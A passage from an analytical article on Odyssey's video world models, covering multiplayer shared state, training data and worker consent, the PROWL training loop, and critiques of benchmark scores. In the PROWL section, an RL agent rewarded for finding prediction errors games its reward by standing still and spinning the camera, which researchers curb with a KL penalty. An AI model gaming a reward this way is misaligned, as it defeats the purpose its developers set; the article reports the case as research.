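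As with Odyssey-2, Odyssey started with a bidirectional model, in this case one that generated finished clips with sound, and used distillation to turn it into a causal one. The difficulty was making the model fast and causal without losing the synchronisation it had learned.

### Agora-1: one shared state, several views

Two players in the same generated room each need a separate video, and the two videos have to agree. If one player shuts a door, the other should find it shut.

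*Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) compares several ways to generate a scene shared by several players. Multiverse, an earlier model, combines the players' views into one split-screen image and predicts that image. Solaris puts the views one after another in a single long sequence of tokens. Four players require four times as many tokens as one player, and 16 times as many comparisons if every token attends to every other. According to Cameron, both models have trouble when players lose sight of each other. A player who hides behind a wall is missing from the opponent's video, so nothing in that video shows where the hidden player should reappear.

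Agora-1 splits the task between two learned models:

next state = *f*(current state, actions of all players)

picture for player *i* = *g*(state, viewpoint of player *i*)

The state is a list of facts about the game, such as each player's position and health. The first model updates the list, and the second, a diffusion transformer, uses it to draw the game from each player's viewpoint. A player behind a wall stays on the list, so the opponent's picture will show that player in the right spot when the player reappears. Cameron credits MultiGen, another earlier system, with the idea of an explicit shared state, but says Agora-1 updates and draws the state differently.

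Odyssey built Agora-1 around *GoldenEye*, a shooting game from 1997, and up to four people can play at once. Hawke ran a live match with audience members at a London conference on 12 June 2026. Because the state is separate, developers can also edit it directly, as Odyssey has done to make new levels.

This comes closer to explicit 3D than anything in the Odyssey-2 series, because the players' positions exist as numbers. But the views can match only on what is in the list. If the list doesn't include bullet marks on a wall, two players may see different marks. Cameron describes the current state model as relatively simple and expects that it can grow.

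A larger obstacle is obtaining the list. Odyssey trained the first model on the game's internal data, which record exactly where everyone is. Nobody has such a record for a video of a kitchen. Cameron hopes to bring shared scenes to the general models through learning alone, without hand-written rules. *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers*, by Mo, Li and colleagues, describes an intermediate approach. It keeps the shared state inside the video model, in special tokens that the model updates after each chunk of video. Training still uses statistics on each agent and a bird's-eye view of the scene, so the method reduces the need for game-like data without removing it.

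### What Odyssey-3 keeps and changes

Odyssey-3 has the same basic design as Max. It is an autoregressive diffusion transformer that needs only a few steps to generate each fragment of video, as Darth Sahara reports.

The clearest change for users is that they can move through a scene in first or third person and turn the camera independently of the character. This makes memory more important, because a user who can look anywhere will more often look back at something the model has already drawn.

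The model comes in two versions. *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) explains that the standard version balances physical accuracy against the cost of generation, while Pro predicts physics better. The standard version generates frames of 832 by 480 pixels and Pro 1280 by 720, or 2.3 times as many pixels per frame. 송 gives the model's size as 14 billion parameters, which Cameron called large for a world model but small beside the trillions in the biggest language models. Odyssey has given Max's size only relative to Pro's, so it is unclear whether Odyssey-3 is larger, or by how much.

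Odyssey has also begun to attach other networks to the model. Max takes an action as input and predicts the picture that follows. For robots and cars, Odyssey trains separate "action decoders" and policies on top of Odyssey-3 to produce the actions themselves. Neither Darth Sahara nor 杨 mentions sound or shared scenes among the new model's features, so Starchild-1 and Agora-1 appear to remain separate projects for now.

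## What is the model trained on, and how?

Odyssey's launch posts name the kinds of material its models learned from, but not the amounts or proportions. Nvidia gave more detail about its own world model, Cosmos 3. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, along with sound, text and records of human and robot actions. Without such figures for Odyssey, outsiders can't tell how much of its models' ability comes from their design and how much from their data.

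### From backpacks to collections of video

Odyssey began by making its own recordings. In November 2024, Cameron introduced a 25-pound (11 kg) backpack with six cameras, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and a motion sensor. The camera company Mosaic built it. As the wearer walked, the backpack filmed in all directions and recorded how far away everything was. The founders had seen self-driving cars trained on similar recordings, but a car can't go into a forest or a cave. Collection began in California, and Cameron planned to extend it to other states and countries.

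At the time, Cameron thought it would be impossible to generate film-quality worlds without a vast amount of 3D recordings, and that synthetic data was far less valuable than observations of real people. Odyssey has since moved away from the first view and softened the second.

Scale probably explains much of the change. Ten walkers who each recorded six hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 15,000 hours of material annually. Even if Nvidia's 400 million videos lasted only ten seconds each, they would total about 1.1 million hours, which the ten walkers would need 74 years to record.

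By May 2025 Odyssey was combining the two approaches. Cameron said Odyssey trained Odyssey-1 first on general video of the world, then on dense video of a few places. The second set sounds like the backpack recordings, though Cameron didn't identify it. In the same post, he set out a new ambition to learn from "decades of real-life video". He argued that models trained on games such as *Minecraft* could never exceed the game's simple physics and short list of moves, whereas real video doesn't impose those limits. He conceded that real video is much harder to learn from, because the pictures are noisy and varied and people's actions are continuous and unpredictable. Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Pro on what Cameron called "an even larger corpus of video and interaction data".

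### The mixture behind Odyssey-3

In December 2026 Cameron gave a fuller account to Nilay Patel, host of *Decoder*, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. According to 송's report of that account, Odyssey uses internet video, licensed first-person footage of people at work, and physics simulations.

Each of these data sources makes up for a weakness in the others. Internet video is plentiful and shows almost everything, but it is full of cuts, and people upload what they find worth watching. Video from a camera on a worker's head shows hands doing a whole job without a break, including the dull parts, and is close to what a robot would see. A physics simulator can record the exact position, action and force at every instant, but only for objects that somebody has programmed. Odyssey has not explained whether its model receives these records or only the simulator's images.

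Video games are another possible source of training data. Cameron told Masters of Scale that they contain many useful interactions and that companies now pay people to play them. They also teach bad habits, and he doesn't want a model to learn driving from people playing *Grand Theft Auto*, where crashing has few consequences. Yet Popa reports that Odyssey has shown Odyssey-3 playing *Grand Theft Auto V*, so the company's single model will have to distinguish that game's rules from those of real roads.

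Training on internet video carries a legal risk. Cameron noted on *Decoder* that early models learned from video scraped from the internet and that this practice is now the subject of lawsuits. In the United States, a central question in such cases is whether copying a work to train a model is "fair use", which doesn't require the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether the result harms the market for the original. Odyssey's position may therefore differ by product, because an interactive video service competes for viewers with the videos it learned from, while a robot that learned to chop onions from a cooking video doesn't.

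On copyright, Cameron says data suppliers have to follow the rules. That is reasonable for footage that Odyssey buys, but a licence for warehouse footage doesn't settle the copyright status of internet video in the same training set. Odyssey also couldn't easily remove a disputed video's influence after training, because that influence is spread across billions of parameters. The company would have to pay the owner or retrain the model.

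Licensed footage raises a different problem, because the people filmed may not have freely agreed to it. 송 describes a group of data companies, most of them little more than a year old, that put cameras on workers and record their tasks. Cameron acknowledged that this "sounds dystopian". Neither that remark nor the word "licensed" shows what the workers agreed to or what they earn from the recordings. In many countries, an employer owns what its staff produce as part of their job, so a valid licence may need only the employer's signature. The workers may have had little choice about wearing the cameras, and customers and colleagues who walk into view have agreed to even less. The footage could also help train a machine to do the workers' jobs.

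Odyssey could answer much of this by publishing the terms it requires of suppliers, such as separate consent and pay for recording. It also has a commercial reason to care, because developers depend more on footage from workers as the legal risk of scraping rises, and 송 describes video data as getting more expensive.

### Three stages of training

The clearest description of Odyssey's training method is Cameron's account of Odyssey-2 Max. He divides the training into three stages and describes each in a sentence or two.

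The first stage is training on a large amount of general video. The model takes part of a video and predicts what follows. Nobody has to label anything, because the video contains the right answer. The model learns in this stage how balls roll, cloth folds and people walk. If Odyssey skipped it, the model would have to learn everything from recordings that include actions, which are much scarcer, and might learn how a ball behaves in one laboratory but nothing about how water behaves.

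In the second stage, the model learns to respond to actions and to signals about particular tasks. After the first stage alone, it could continue a video of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, but it would not add a hand if a user typed "a hand blocks the ball".

Even a large amount of ordinary video wouldn't teach this, because people choose their actions to suit the situation. They open umbrellas when it is raining, so in ordinary video an open umbrella is a good sign of rain. If a user told a model trained on such video to open an umbrella on a sunny street, the model might generate rain. It would have learned the probability of rain given that somebody *has opened* an umbrella, but the user needs the probability of rain if somebody *is made to open* one. To separate the two, the training data must include actions that don't simply follow from the scene, such as opening an umbrella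 in dry weather.

The developers also need to know which action took place. Home videos don't include this information, unlike games, which can log every button press. Developers often train a second network on a small set of recordings with known actions. It learns to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and can then label the rest of the video. Odyssey has claimed since Odyssey-1 that its models learn actions from video, but hasn't published its method.

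The third stage trains the model to stay stable over long rollouts. Without it, the model would have trained only on real frames and would drift once it had to build on frames it had generated. Odyssey made Odyssey-1 stable by narrowing it to a few places, and this stage is meant to make Max stable without that restriction.

Long sequences also give a model more of the context it needs to predict what happens next. Cameron explains this with arithmetic in *The Dawn of a World Simulator*. Nobody can say what comes after "=" on its own, but almost anyone can say what comes after "2+3=". Many video clips leave out the earlier events that a prediction depends on. If a clip begins after someone has put the lid on a pot, a model can only guess whether the pot is full and what will come out when it tips over, whereas a longer clip would show the soup going in.

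Cameron has not published a test of Max with one of the stages left out, so it is unknown how much each stage contributes. Making the model causal and making it fast each require their own training, but it is unclear at which stage Odyssey does this.

Max has three times as many parameters as Odyssey-2 Pro, and Odyssey used ten times as much computation to train it. These figures allow a rough estimate of the data. For a transformer, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes:

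10 / 3 ≈ 3.3

So Max probably processed about three times as many tokens as Pro, counting repeated passes over the same data. The ratio may be lower, because long sequences require more computation per token. Hawke mentioned a jump from one billion to fifteen billion parameters in the talk that Air Street Press summarises. If the larger number refers to Max, Pro has about five billion.

Cameron attributes new behaviour in Max to this increase in scale. That is plausible, but Odyssey enlarged the model, the data and the training together, so comparing Max with Pro can't show which mattered most. Knowing that would be worth a lot of money to a company choosing between buying more chips and buying more footage.

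### PROWL: an agent that looks for the model's mistakes

Adding more video of the same kind helps a model less and less. People mostly film ordinary behaviour that goes well, so the training data contains thousands of cups standing on tables and very few sliding off. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to find these rare cases deliberately. Four of the six researchers, including Hawke, worked only at Odyssey, and the lead author worked at both Odyssey and University College London.

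They used *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig, build and explore. Their world model was not one of Odyssey's. It was Wan2.1, a public text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, which they retrained to take *Minecraft* actions and predict 0.6 seconds of video at a time. In the first phase it learned from recordings of people searching for a cave. The second phase is a loop:

1. An agent plays the real game for a while, and the program records its actions and the resulting video. The agent starts as a copy of VPT, an existing model that learned to play from online videos.
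2. The world model receives the opening of that video and the same list of actions, and predicts the rest.
3. The program compares the prediction with what happened in the game and gives the recording a score. A high score means a bad prediction.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that it gets higher scores, which makes it better at finding situations the model predicts badly.
5. The recordings go into a store, ranked by score. The world model trains on a mixture of about half stored failures and half ordinary human play.
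6. The program scores the stored recordings again with the improved model, and the loop repeats.

The score has three parts:

score = latent error + λ × motion error + change in latent error

Latent error is the distance between the predicted and the real frames in compressed form. Motion error compares how each pixel moves from one frame to the next, so it detects when a model draws a convincing forest but turns the camera the wrong way. The program rescales both errors against the other recordings in the store, then weights the motion error by the number λ. The last part compares a recording's error with its error at the previous check. Once the model has learned to predict a recording, that recording's score falls and the program stops spending time on it.

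In the paper, the agent plays the actual game of *Minecraft*, not a learned version of it, as Air Street Press describes. The method depends on this because only the actual game can show the correct outcome to compare with the model's prediction. The same method would be much harder to use for a kitchen, because a robot would have to knock over the pan to find out whether the model had predicted the spill correctly.

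An agent that earns its reward from bad predictions can also cheat. Hawke described how it would stand still and spin the camera at high speed. The model predicts this badly, but practising on it teaches the model little about the game. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty when the agent behaves too differently from the original VPT. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

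KL = sum over actions of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent takes an action, and *q* is the probability that VPT would. Suppose VPT spins the camera 1% of the time. An agent that spins it 2% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.004, while one that spins it half the time has a KL divergence of about 1.6, roughly 400 times as much. With the weakest penalty the researchers tried, the agent started spinning the camera late in training, but stronger penalties prevented this.

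Any model may improve with extra training, so as a control the researchers gave a second copy the same amount of extra training on games played by the unchanged VPT, which did not seek out failures. They then tested all the versions on 300 clips of people doing three tasks absent from the first phase: making a waterfall, building a village house and penning animals. A separate test used 30 clips and let each model run for 10.8 seconds. Lower numbers are better in both tests.

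| Measure | First phase only | Extra training on VPT's play | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion error, all 300 clips | 28.16 | 25.61 | 24.60 |
| Motion error, hardest 30 clips | 37.14 | 31.56 | 29.38 |
| Latent error, all 300 clips | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Latent error, hardest 30 clips | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Visible difference from the real frame after 10 seconds | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 |

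PROWL came first on every measure, but most of its gain in motion came from extra training on ordinary play. That training accounted for 2.55 of the 3.56 reduction in motion error, or 72%, and the search for failures accounted for the other 28%. On the hardest clips, PROWL's lead over the control grows from 4% to 7% in motion error but shrinks from 2.5% to 1.6% in latent error. Güzel and colleagues write that the advantage widens on these clips, but against the control this holds only for motion error.

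PROWL did better on the long test. It brought the picture after ten seconds about 7% closer to the real game, whereas ordinary extra training made no difference. The agent also found 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor VPT's play, and PROWL's motion error on these was 9% lower than the control's.

These are modest gains from a small experiment. The researchers ran each version only once, so they can't say how much of a 4% difference is luck. They used one PROWL setting for the 300 clips and another for the long test, each designed to do well on that kind of test, so no single model produced the whole right-hand column. By the paper's own formula, the model's motion is still wrong by about 25 pixels per frame on average, in a picture 832 pixels wide.

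PROWL is good evidence that the choice of training examples matters as well as their number. Odyssey hasn't announced that it used the method for Max or Odyssey-3, so PROWL isn't evidence about either.

### What video cannot record

Some facts never reach the camera at all, and no choice of clips can supply them. Force is the most important for robots. Newton's second law gives the acceleration of an object as

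*a* = *F* / *m*

where *F* is the force on it and *m* its mass. A video shows the acceleration. If someone doubles both the force and the mass, the video stays exactly the same, so a model that learns from it can work out the ratio but neither of the two numbers.

A robot has to get physical quantities right. A two-fingered gripper can hold a cup only if each finger presses with a force of at least *mg* / 2*μ*, where *m* is the cup's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *μ* measures how well the cup's surface grips. A 0.3 kg cup with a *μ* of 0.5 needs about 3 newtons per finger. If the cup is wet and *μ* drops to 0.2, it needs more than 7, even though it can look identical to the dry cup.

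Video contains indirect clues about properties such as weight. A person lifting a heavy box leans back and moves slowly, and a sofa cushion sinks further under an adult than under a child. Cameron relies on similar clues in his reply to doubts about robots, arguing that a model trained on enough video can infer from the light on a cup that it is plastic. This should help a robot make a sensible first guess, but it doesn't replace a fingertip sensor, which can detect when an object starts to slip.

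AWS's *World Models and the Multimodal AI Stack Rewriting the Rules of Robotics* points out that generating video for robots assumes video captures enough about the physical world. The article also criticizes these models as inefficient, because they use a great deal of computation to predict every pixel, including many that are irrelevant to the task. A robot reaching for a cup, for example, has little use for an accurate prediction of the wallpaper. Video includes such details but omits forces because a camera records whatever reflects light, regardless of its importance to the task.

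Odyssey has begun to add other kinds of data. Starchild-1 also learns from sound, and Odyssey presents it as a step beyond models "that learn only from visual observation". Sound carries some information that pictures lack. For example, a full barrel sounds different from an empty one when someone knocks on it. The simulations in Odyssey-3's training data could supply forces directly, if Odyssey uses them that way.

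Hawke argued at the June conference that visual data is the right place to start because there is far more of it than of any other kind. He recommends a conventional simulator that solves the equations for precise calculations of turbulent flow. He thinks learned models are better at crowds, contact between objects and the messiness of real scenes, which are hard to write equations for. His claim about contact is doubtful. A learned model may well show a hand closing round a cup more convincingly than a conventional simulator could, but an engineer designing the hand also needs to know how hard it squeezed.

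## How closely do the simulations follow real physics?

Odyssey has reported scores on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In VBench 2 and PAI-Bench, an AI judge answers questions about the generated video. Physics-IQ Verified compares the video with a recording of a real experiment. WorldMark mainly measures how well a scene responds to the user's controls, so it is a weak test of physics. Every published score for an Odyssey model comes from Odyssey, and none of the papers that introduced these benchmarks includes results for one.

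### The tests with an AI judge

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, describe a test with 18 parts, of which four make up the physics score:

- mechanics, such as gravity and buoyancy
- thermotics, meaning changes of state such as freezing and boiling
- material, such as how paints mix or what dissolves in water
- multi-view consistency, meaning whether things keep their shape as the camera moves

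Each part has about 70 written prompts. For the first three parts, a language model works out in advance what a viewer ought to see. For a prompt about a stone dropped into a pond, the judge might have to answer whether the stone sinks. One of the harder prompts is about dry ice at −90°C. Dry ice normally turns to gas at about −78°C, so a model that has only learned to draw fog around it may get this wrong. The fourth part needs no judge, because ordinary software can match points on an object from frame to frame.

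*PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,044 real clips of driving, robots, factories and everyday life, each paired with a caption and five or six questions. A model generates a video from each caption, and its score is the percentage of questions about these videos that the judge answers as expected. Physics is one of six subject areas. Separate measures cover picture quality and how much the subject and background change between frames.

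A judge of this kind can miss errors of degree. If a ball falls 20% too slowly, the answer to "does the ball fall?" is still yes. The judge also makes mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the original footage, which obeys physics by definition, the footage scored only 93.1 on the physics questions. Still, people who compared pairs of videos for physical plausibility ranked the models in much the same way as the judge, with a correlation of 0.86.

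### Odyssey-2 Max against earlier models and rivals

Cameron published these scores when Max came out in April 2026. The last column gives Zhou and colleagues' results for real footage.

| Measure | Odyssey-2 | Odyssey-2 Pro | Odyssey-2 Max | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench 2 physics | 48.58 | 49.67 | 58.52 | not tested |
| PAI-Bench physics | 89.50 | 91.67 | 93.02 | 93.1 |
| Subject consistency | 93.40 | 94.67 | 94.15 | 93.3 |
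| Background consistency | 92.30 | 95.84 | 94.08 | 94.2 |
| Motion smoothness | 99.40 | 99.50 | 99.10 | 99.1 |
| Image quality | 68.20 | 67.46 | 71.17 | 68.4 |

The VBench 2 result is the better evidence of progress. Max scored almost nine points higher than Pro, whereas Pro had scored only one point higher than the original Odyssey-2. If each of the roughly 280 prompts is scored pass or fail, chance could easily move a score by three points, but a gain of nine is probably real.

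On PAI-Bench, Max gained 1.35 points. If physics accounts for a sixth of the questions, or about 940, that is about 13 more questions answered as expected. The larger problem is that the test is no longer useful for telling good models apart, because Max now scores level with real footage even though its physics can't be as good as reality's.

Cameron also writes that smoothness and consistency improved similarly as the models grew. This is true only of the two consistency measures, and only in comparison with the original Odyssey-2. Compared with Pro, subject consistency fell by 0.5 points, background consistency by 1.8 and motion smoothness by 0.4.

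The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Max is worse. These measures give higher scores when frames resemble each other, so a frozen picture would score almost perfectly. Pro scored higher than real footage on all three, which suggests that its scenes changed too little. Max's scores are all closer to those of real footage. Max may have generated more movement, which would be an improvement, but Cameron's post doesn't report how much things moved.

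#### A row with misplaced numbers

Cameron's table lists a PAI-Bench physics score of 93.02 for Max and 93.50 for Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B. This seems to contradict his claim that Max has the highest physics score of any world model in the comparison.

That row is almost certainly wrong. It gives the Nvidia model 99.1 for background consistency, well above real footage, and 70.0 for motion smoothness, where the lowest score among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested was 94.9. Moving every number one column to the right would give plausible scores of 93.5 for subject consistency, 94.8 for background consistency, 99.1 for motion smoothness and 70.0 for image quality, close to those of the smaller Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B.

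The PAI-Bench paper doesn't include Nvidia's 14B model, so it can't be used to check whether the shift is real. Odyssey copied the other two Nvidia rows correctly. If the shift is real, the 14B model's physics score is missing from the table, and Max's lead on PAI-Bench doesn't include a comparison with what may be its strongest competitor. On VBench 2, Max leads the 14B model by 58.52 to 44.92.

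Nvidia has since released a newer generation, *Cosmos 3*, so Cameron's comparison was already out of date by the time the funding round closed.

#### The missing video generators

A caption in Cameron's post says that Max beats "leading world models and bidirectional video models". The footnote beneath it says Odyssey left bidirectional models out because they can't respond to a user. But VBench 2 doesn't require them to, since a model only receives a prompt and returns a video. Zheng and colleagues had already tested four bidirectional models this way in early 2025. The averages below assume the four parts count equally.

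| Model | Mechanics | Material | Thermotics | Multi-view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.6 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 67.1 | 21.8 | 63.2 |
| HunyuanVideo | 76.1 | 64.4 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 60.2 |
| Odyssey-2 Max | – | – | – | – | 58.5 |
| Sora | 62.2 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 57.2 |

Max would rank fourth of five, although the gaps to Sora and HunyuanVideo are too small to mean much. So the caption is wrong, at least on this test. The result is still respectable for a model that runs live. CogVideoX-1.5 needed more than five minutes on eight data-centre chips to make a single video, and it could draw on the whole clip when generating each frame.

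CogVideoX-1.5 was the best of the four generators at mechanics, material and thermotics, but its objects changed shape badly as the camera moved. An average can hide such differences. Cameron gives only the total for Max, so Max could be good at mechanics and poor at keeping shapes steady, or the reverse.

### Physics-IQ Verified: continuing a filmed experiment

Physics-IQ doesn't use a judge. It consists of 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism, each run twice and filmed from three angles. Each recording lasts eight seconds. The model receives a description of the set-up and either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, and has to generate the remaining five seconds.

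A program then compares the result with what happened. Three of its four measures use the overlap between the areas where something moved:

overlap = area that moved in both videos / area that moved in either video

The first of these measures compares where things moved, the second where and when, and the third where and how much. The fourth is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two videos.

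Even a perfect model couldn't match the recording exactly, because dominoes never fall the same way twice. The second take of each experiment therefore provides a fair standard. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) introduced a revised benchmark that scores each video by averaging four ratios, none of which can exceed 1. For the overlaps, the ratio is the model's result divided by the second take's. For pixels, the division is reversed because a smaller number is better.

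Here is a made-up example:

| Measure | Second real take | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Where and when | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Where and how much | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pixel difference | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.54, or a score of 54, which doesn't mean the model got 54% of the physics right. The ball may have taken the correct path at the wrong speed, which would lower the second measure more than the first.

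Rädsch and colleagues revised the benchmark because 69 of its 198 prompts were unclear or wrong, and irrelevant motion affected the score in 59 videos. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without giving the ball's speed, so it was impossible to predict whether it would knock the duck over. Among the six models tested, the corrections reversed the order of four of the 15 possible pairs, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

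Odyssey-3 Pro scored 66.1 when it received video rather than a single frame. Popa reports that Odyssey calls this the highest score on the leaderboard, in a comparison that included models from Nvidia and Black Forest Labs. The six models in the paper started from only a single frame. A still picture of a rolling ball doesn't show its speed, so their scores aren't comparable with Odyssey's.

### How eight attempts raise a score

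The score of 66.1 counts only the best of eight attempts at each task. Rädsch and colleagues instead had each model generate four complete sets of videos and reported how much the scores varied between sets.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a ball lands on the edge of a brick and, in the real recording, bounces left. A model has no idea which way the ball will go. Half of its videos show it bouncing left and score 80, and the other half show it bouncing right and score 30. One attempt therefore scores 55 on average. With eight attempts, the model fails only if all of them go right, which happens once in 2⁸ = 256 tries:

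80 × 255/256 + 30 × 1/256 = 79.8

The score has gone up by 25 points, and the model still has no idea which way the ball will bounce.

Real attempts usually differ by less than this. If the scores for one task follow a bell curve, the best of eight attempts is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. The table's figures are calculated backwards from 66.1.

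| Standard deviation between attempts | Gain from taking the best of eight | Average score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.8 | 63.3 |
| 5 points | 7.1 | 59.0 |
| 10 points | 14.2 | 51.9 |

Popa doesn't report how much Odyssey-3 Pro's attempts varied, or whether the other models on the leaderboard also had eight tries. If they had only one, much of Odyssey's lead could come from the extra tries. If a program chose the best attempt by comparing all eight with the recording, customers couldn't do the same, because they don't yet know what will happen. If a second model chose it without seeing the recording, customers could use the method, but it would take eight times as much computing.

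The argument for counting a model's best attempt is weaker for Physics-IQ Verified than for self-driving cars. Engineers who work on those cars often judge a prediction model by the best of several predicted paths, since a pedestrian might do any of several things and the car has to be ready for all of them. For Physics-IQ Verified, Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that a person who read one and saw the first frame could predict the outcome with confidence, so a model that can simulate the experiment shouldn't need eight attempts.

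### WorldMark: control and memory

In *WorldMark*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten interactive models the same 100 pictures and the same commands, such as "walk forward, then turn left", in runs of 20 to 60 seconds. The pictures show real or stylised scenes in first or third person. Nine measures cover whether the view moves as commanded, how quickly and steadily it does so, whether a place looks the same when the user returns to it, and image quality. Xu and colleagues left out how objects in the scene move, because it is hard to separate from the movement of the camera, so a model could score well even if its objects moved in physically impossible ways.

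By its own evaluation, Odyssey-3 came first in three of the four categories, and 杨 gives the scores. The paper has no overall score for each category, so Odyssey must have combined the measures somehow. For comparison, the table shows the best result among the ten published models, using a plain average of the 13 numbers that Xu and colleagues report for each. (Four of the nine measures have separate values for moving and turning.)

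| Category | Best of the ten published models | Odyssey-3 |
|---|---|---|
| First person, real | Lyra 2.0, 84.4 | Not first |
| First person, stylised | LingBot-World, 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Third person, real | HY-World 1.5, 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Third person, stylised | HY-World 1.5, 75.1 | 76.3 |

If Odyssey averaged the numbers in the same way, its leads are between 0.2 and 2.1 points. It also had few competitors in third person, where only five of the ten models could take part. Xu and colleagues excluded closed commercial systems such as Genie 3 because those systems could only be operated by hand. The category that Odyssey-3 didn't win, real scenes in first person, is the closest to what a robot or car sees through its own cameras.

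Among the ten models in WorldMark, those with the best-looking pictures tended to be the slowest to respond to movement commands. Yume 1.5 had the best perceptual quality in real first-person scenes but came last for both the accuracy and the speed of its response to these commands. An impressive video is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone is using it, which matters when judging Odyssey's demonstrations.

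### Has a model that predicts convincing video learned physics?

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Physics-IQ, describes two camps. One holds that a model that learns to predict video also learns physical laws. The other holds that such models are sophisticated predictors of realistic-looking pixels, without understanding anything.

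Odyssey belongs to the first camp. In December 2025 Cameron wrote that a world simulator "learns the laws of the world directly from data". He argues that language models had to learn grammar and meaning to predict the next word, and that a video model likewise has to learn physics to predict the next frame. The jump from Pro to Max on VBench 2 fits this view, since a larger model with more training made fewer physical mistakes.

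The sceptics reply that a model can make few mistakes without knowing any laws. Take the time a ball needs to fall from a height *h*:

*t* = √(2*h* / *g*)

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². Imagine a model that has never learned this formula. It has seen balls fall from 1 metre (0.45 seconds) and from 3 metres (0.78 seconds), and draws a straight line between the two.

| Height | Correct time | Straight-line guess | Error |
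|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.64 s | 0.62 s | 0.02 s |
| 20 m | 2.02 s | 3.59 s | 1.57 s |

In a fall from 2 metres, the error is less than half a frame at 20 frames a second, too small for any benchmark to detect. In a fall from 20 metres, the ball stays in the air a second and a half too long. An enormous set of training videos includes falls from many heights, so a model trained on it seldom has to extrapolate that far. The model can therefore do very well on tests that resemble its training data, whichever camp is right.

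Testing a model outside the range of its training helps show whether it has learned physical laws or is imitating examples. A 2024 paper by Bingyi Kang and colleagues, "How far is video generation from world model", did this with video models trained on simple simulated scenes, such as colliding balls. The models predicted accurately within the range of speeds and sizes they had trained on, but failed outside it, where they tended to imitate the most similar example they had seen. This is strong evidence about those models but weaker evidence about today's, which are larger and have learned from far more varied video.

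More recent work gives the optimists some support. In "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues found that Google's Veo 3 could do many visual tasks it wasn't trained for, including some that depend on the physical properties of objects. Three of these researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ, and according to that project's page, video models "lack physical understanding despite sometimes achieving visual realism". The camps overlap more than the debate suggests, and a model may well have learned some regularities properly and others only by imitation.

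Video models can also get good scores because another program has added detail to their prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested four generators, and the three that used prompts rewritten this way did best on physics. If the rewritten prompt describes the ice cube shrinking while a puddle spreads around it, the video model only has to draw that, because the other program has supplied the physics. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a good prompt can make up for a lack of understanding. It is unclear whether Odyssey used rewritten prompts for Max.

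The dispute hardly matters for many uses. In a game, a ball falling from a table only has to look convincing, and imitation is good enough for that. The dispute does matter to an engineer simulating something rare or new, because there may be no similar example to imitate.

#### Longer runs

Most physics tests use clips of a few seconds, too short for drift to have much effect. Two independent benchmarks from 2026 test interactive models over several commands or longer runs. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on picture quality, consistency, physics, and how well they followed the prompt and the user's commands. No model was strong in all of these areas.

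*WorldOdysseyBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the company despite its name, tests models in runs of 10 to 60 seconds. It scores physics only where the model has carried out the user's command. Otherwise, a model told to walk into a stack of boxes could score well by ignoring the command and leaving the boxes undisturbed. The benchmark also checks the picture in segments throughout the run, because it can deteriorate midway and recover by the end. Even the best of the more than ten models tested got only moderate scores. The abstract doesn't name the models, so the result describes the field rather than Odyssey in particular.

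A third test had a similar result. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026) reports that the top score on a new exam about physical laws was only 57. The article appeared on 8 October, the day Odyssey-3 came out.

These results make it unlikely that Odyssey has solved the problem, but they don't show how closely its models follow real physics. Odyssey rates Max as stable for at least two minutes, twice the length of the longest run in *WorldOdysseyBench*. Both physics scores in the launch post come from benchmarks designed for short clips, so they can't show whether a ball still falls correctly in the second minute.

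## Can the model control robots, cars and drones?

A model that predicts the results of an action doesn't by itself choose which action to take. A policy is the part of a system that uses sensor data to decide what a machine does next. Air Street Press reports that in June 2026 Hawke still distinguished predictive models from policies and called Odyssey's product a "general-purpose neural simulator".

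Four months later, on 8 October, Odyssey launched Odyssey-3 and presented it as a basis for both, with demonstrations on robot arms, humanoids, a car and drones. 송 describes an unveiling at Amazon's re:Invent conference in Las Vegas in December, but by then developers had had access to a research preview for about eight weeks.

Developers can use a world model to control machines in two main ways. They can train a policy inside the simulated world, or they can use a little data from each machine to adapt the world model itself to produce actions.

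### Practising in a simulated world

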